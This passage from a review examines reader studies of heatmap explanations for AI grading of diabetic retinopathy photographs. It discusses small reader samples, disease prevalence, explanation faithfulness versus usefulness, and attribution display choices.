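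Neither experiment showed readers an explanation, so we don't know from them whether one would have helped readers resist the network's errors. In the study by Djoumessi and colleagues, the network was wrong on 15 photographs per condition, so the six readers made 90 decisions on such photographs in each condition. Neither the network's answer nor the boxes changed accuracy significantly on these photographs. Ninety decisions per condition are too few to establish Djoumessi and colleagues' conclusion that the errors did no harm. If readers were right about half the time, a difference of less than about 15 percentage points between two conditions would usually not be significant.

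Evidence from other kinds of medical image gives little reason to expect heatmaps to protect people grading photographs from a classifier's errors. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Only six explicitly tested whether explanations stop people from accepting wrong outputs. Two found that explanations helped, two found that they made the problem worse, one found no effect and one had mixed results.

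Both successful studies used displays designed to make doctors weigh alternatives. One showed evidence for and against a diagnosis, and the other showed similar past cases. Ud Din and colleagues also cite an experiment with 92 radiologists and 2,760 decisions, in which heatmaps did not reduce reliance on wrong suggestions. Those heatmaps were drawn by hand, so the experiment tested how people respond to highlighted regions rather than any particular method of generating them.

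Explanations that are easier to check may work better. *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* describes a 2026 experiment in which participants checked AI outputs against chest X-rays. They looked back and forth between the two more often when the output was wrong, especially if the explanation was checkable. They also spent longer looking at the X-ray. They rejected somewhat more of the wrong outputs, but the evidence for that was weak. Readers need to look more to catch an error, but they can look at the right place and still agree with the software.

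### From study photographs to patients

The three DR studies had 6, 10 and 17 readers. Groups of this size are common, since 33 of the 51 studies that Ud Din and colleagues reviewed had ten clinicians or fewer. Many decisions from a few readers can make a study look larger than it is. Djoumessi and colleagues had six readers, so one unusually trusting reader could contribute a sixth of the data. They calculated their confidence intervals as if the 360 decisions in each condition were independent, so the intervals don't allow for differences in how individual readers respond to boxes.

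Whether explanations are worthwhile also depends on the share of eyes that are diseased. In the BagNet study, two-thirds of the photographs showed DR. Adding boxes to the network's answer raised accuracy by 11.7 percentage points on mild disease and lowered it by 2.5 points on healthy eyes. If both differences were real, then among 900 healthy people and 100 with mild disease, the boxes would help readers find 12 more cases but produce about 22 more false positives. With equal numbers of healthy and mild eyes, the same boxes would look like a clear improvement.

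All three studies used stored photographs, so the readers' answers had no consequences for patients, and doctors may behave differently at work. Ud Din and colleagues describe an emergency department where 45 physicians did not change their diagnoses when they received AI predictions with Grad-CAM heatmaps for chest X-rays during the COVID-19 pandemic. A study of neck artery ultrasound scans at three centres found an improvement, so the result depends on the task and the setting.

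### Better grading with an unfaithful map

A heatmap can improve a doctor's grading even if it misrepresents how the network graded the photograph. For example, a network might grade by a yellow cast while its heatmap highlights haemorrhages. The heatmap could still help the doctor notice a haemorrhage they had missed and correctly refer the patient.

A map that correctly shows which parts of a photograph influenced the classifier may not help people grade the photograph more accurately. It might highlight the whole retina evenly, which wouldn't help anyone find a haemorrhage.

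How software displays a map can widen this gap. Sundararajan, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Principled Visualizations for Deep Network Attributions*, found that an ordinary display of a million-pixel image shows only about the 500 highest-scoring pixels. Covering 80% of the total attribution takes about 150,000. They recommend capping the highest values so that weaker ones show. On a photograph with severe DR, this revealed lesions that the ordinary display had not shown, and both ophthalmologists who compared the two versions preferred the capped one.

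They also make the map easier to read by filling small holes and removing stray specks, but on a retina a stray speck may be the network's response to a single microaneurysm. A display tuned to highlight what doctors already consider important might well score highest in a reader study, but Sundararajan and colleagues warn that it could cause confirmation bias and hide cases where the network reaches its prediction differently than doctors would.

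Researchers can test whether readers benefit from an explanation's content by giving them a false one. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes a test in which doctors chose insulin doses for ten cases without knowing that the explanations had been shuffled. For DR, researchers could show some readers the network's real heatmap and others a map from a simple spot filter, with the same grade beside each map. If both groups graded equally well, the benefit would come from having spots pointed out. None of the three DR studies included this comparison.
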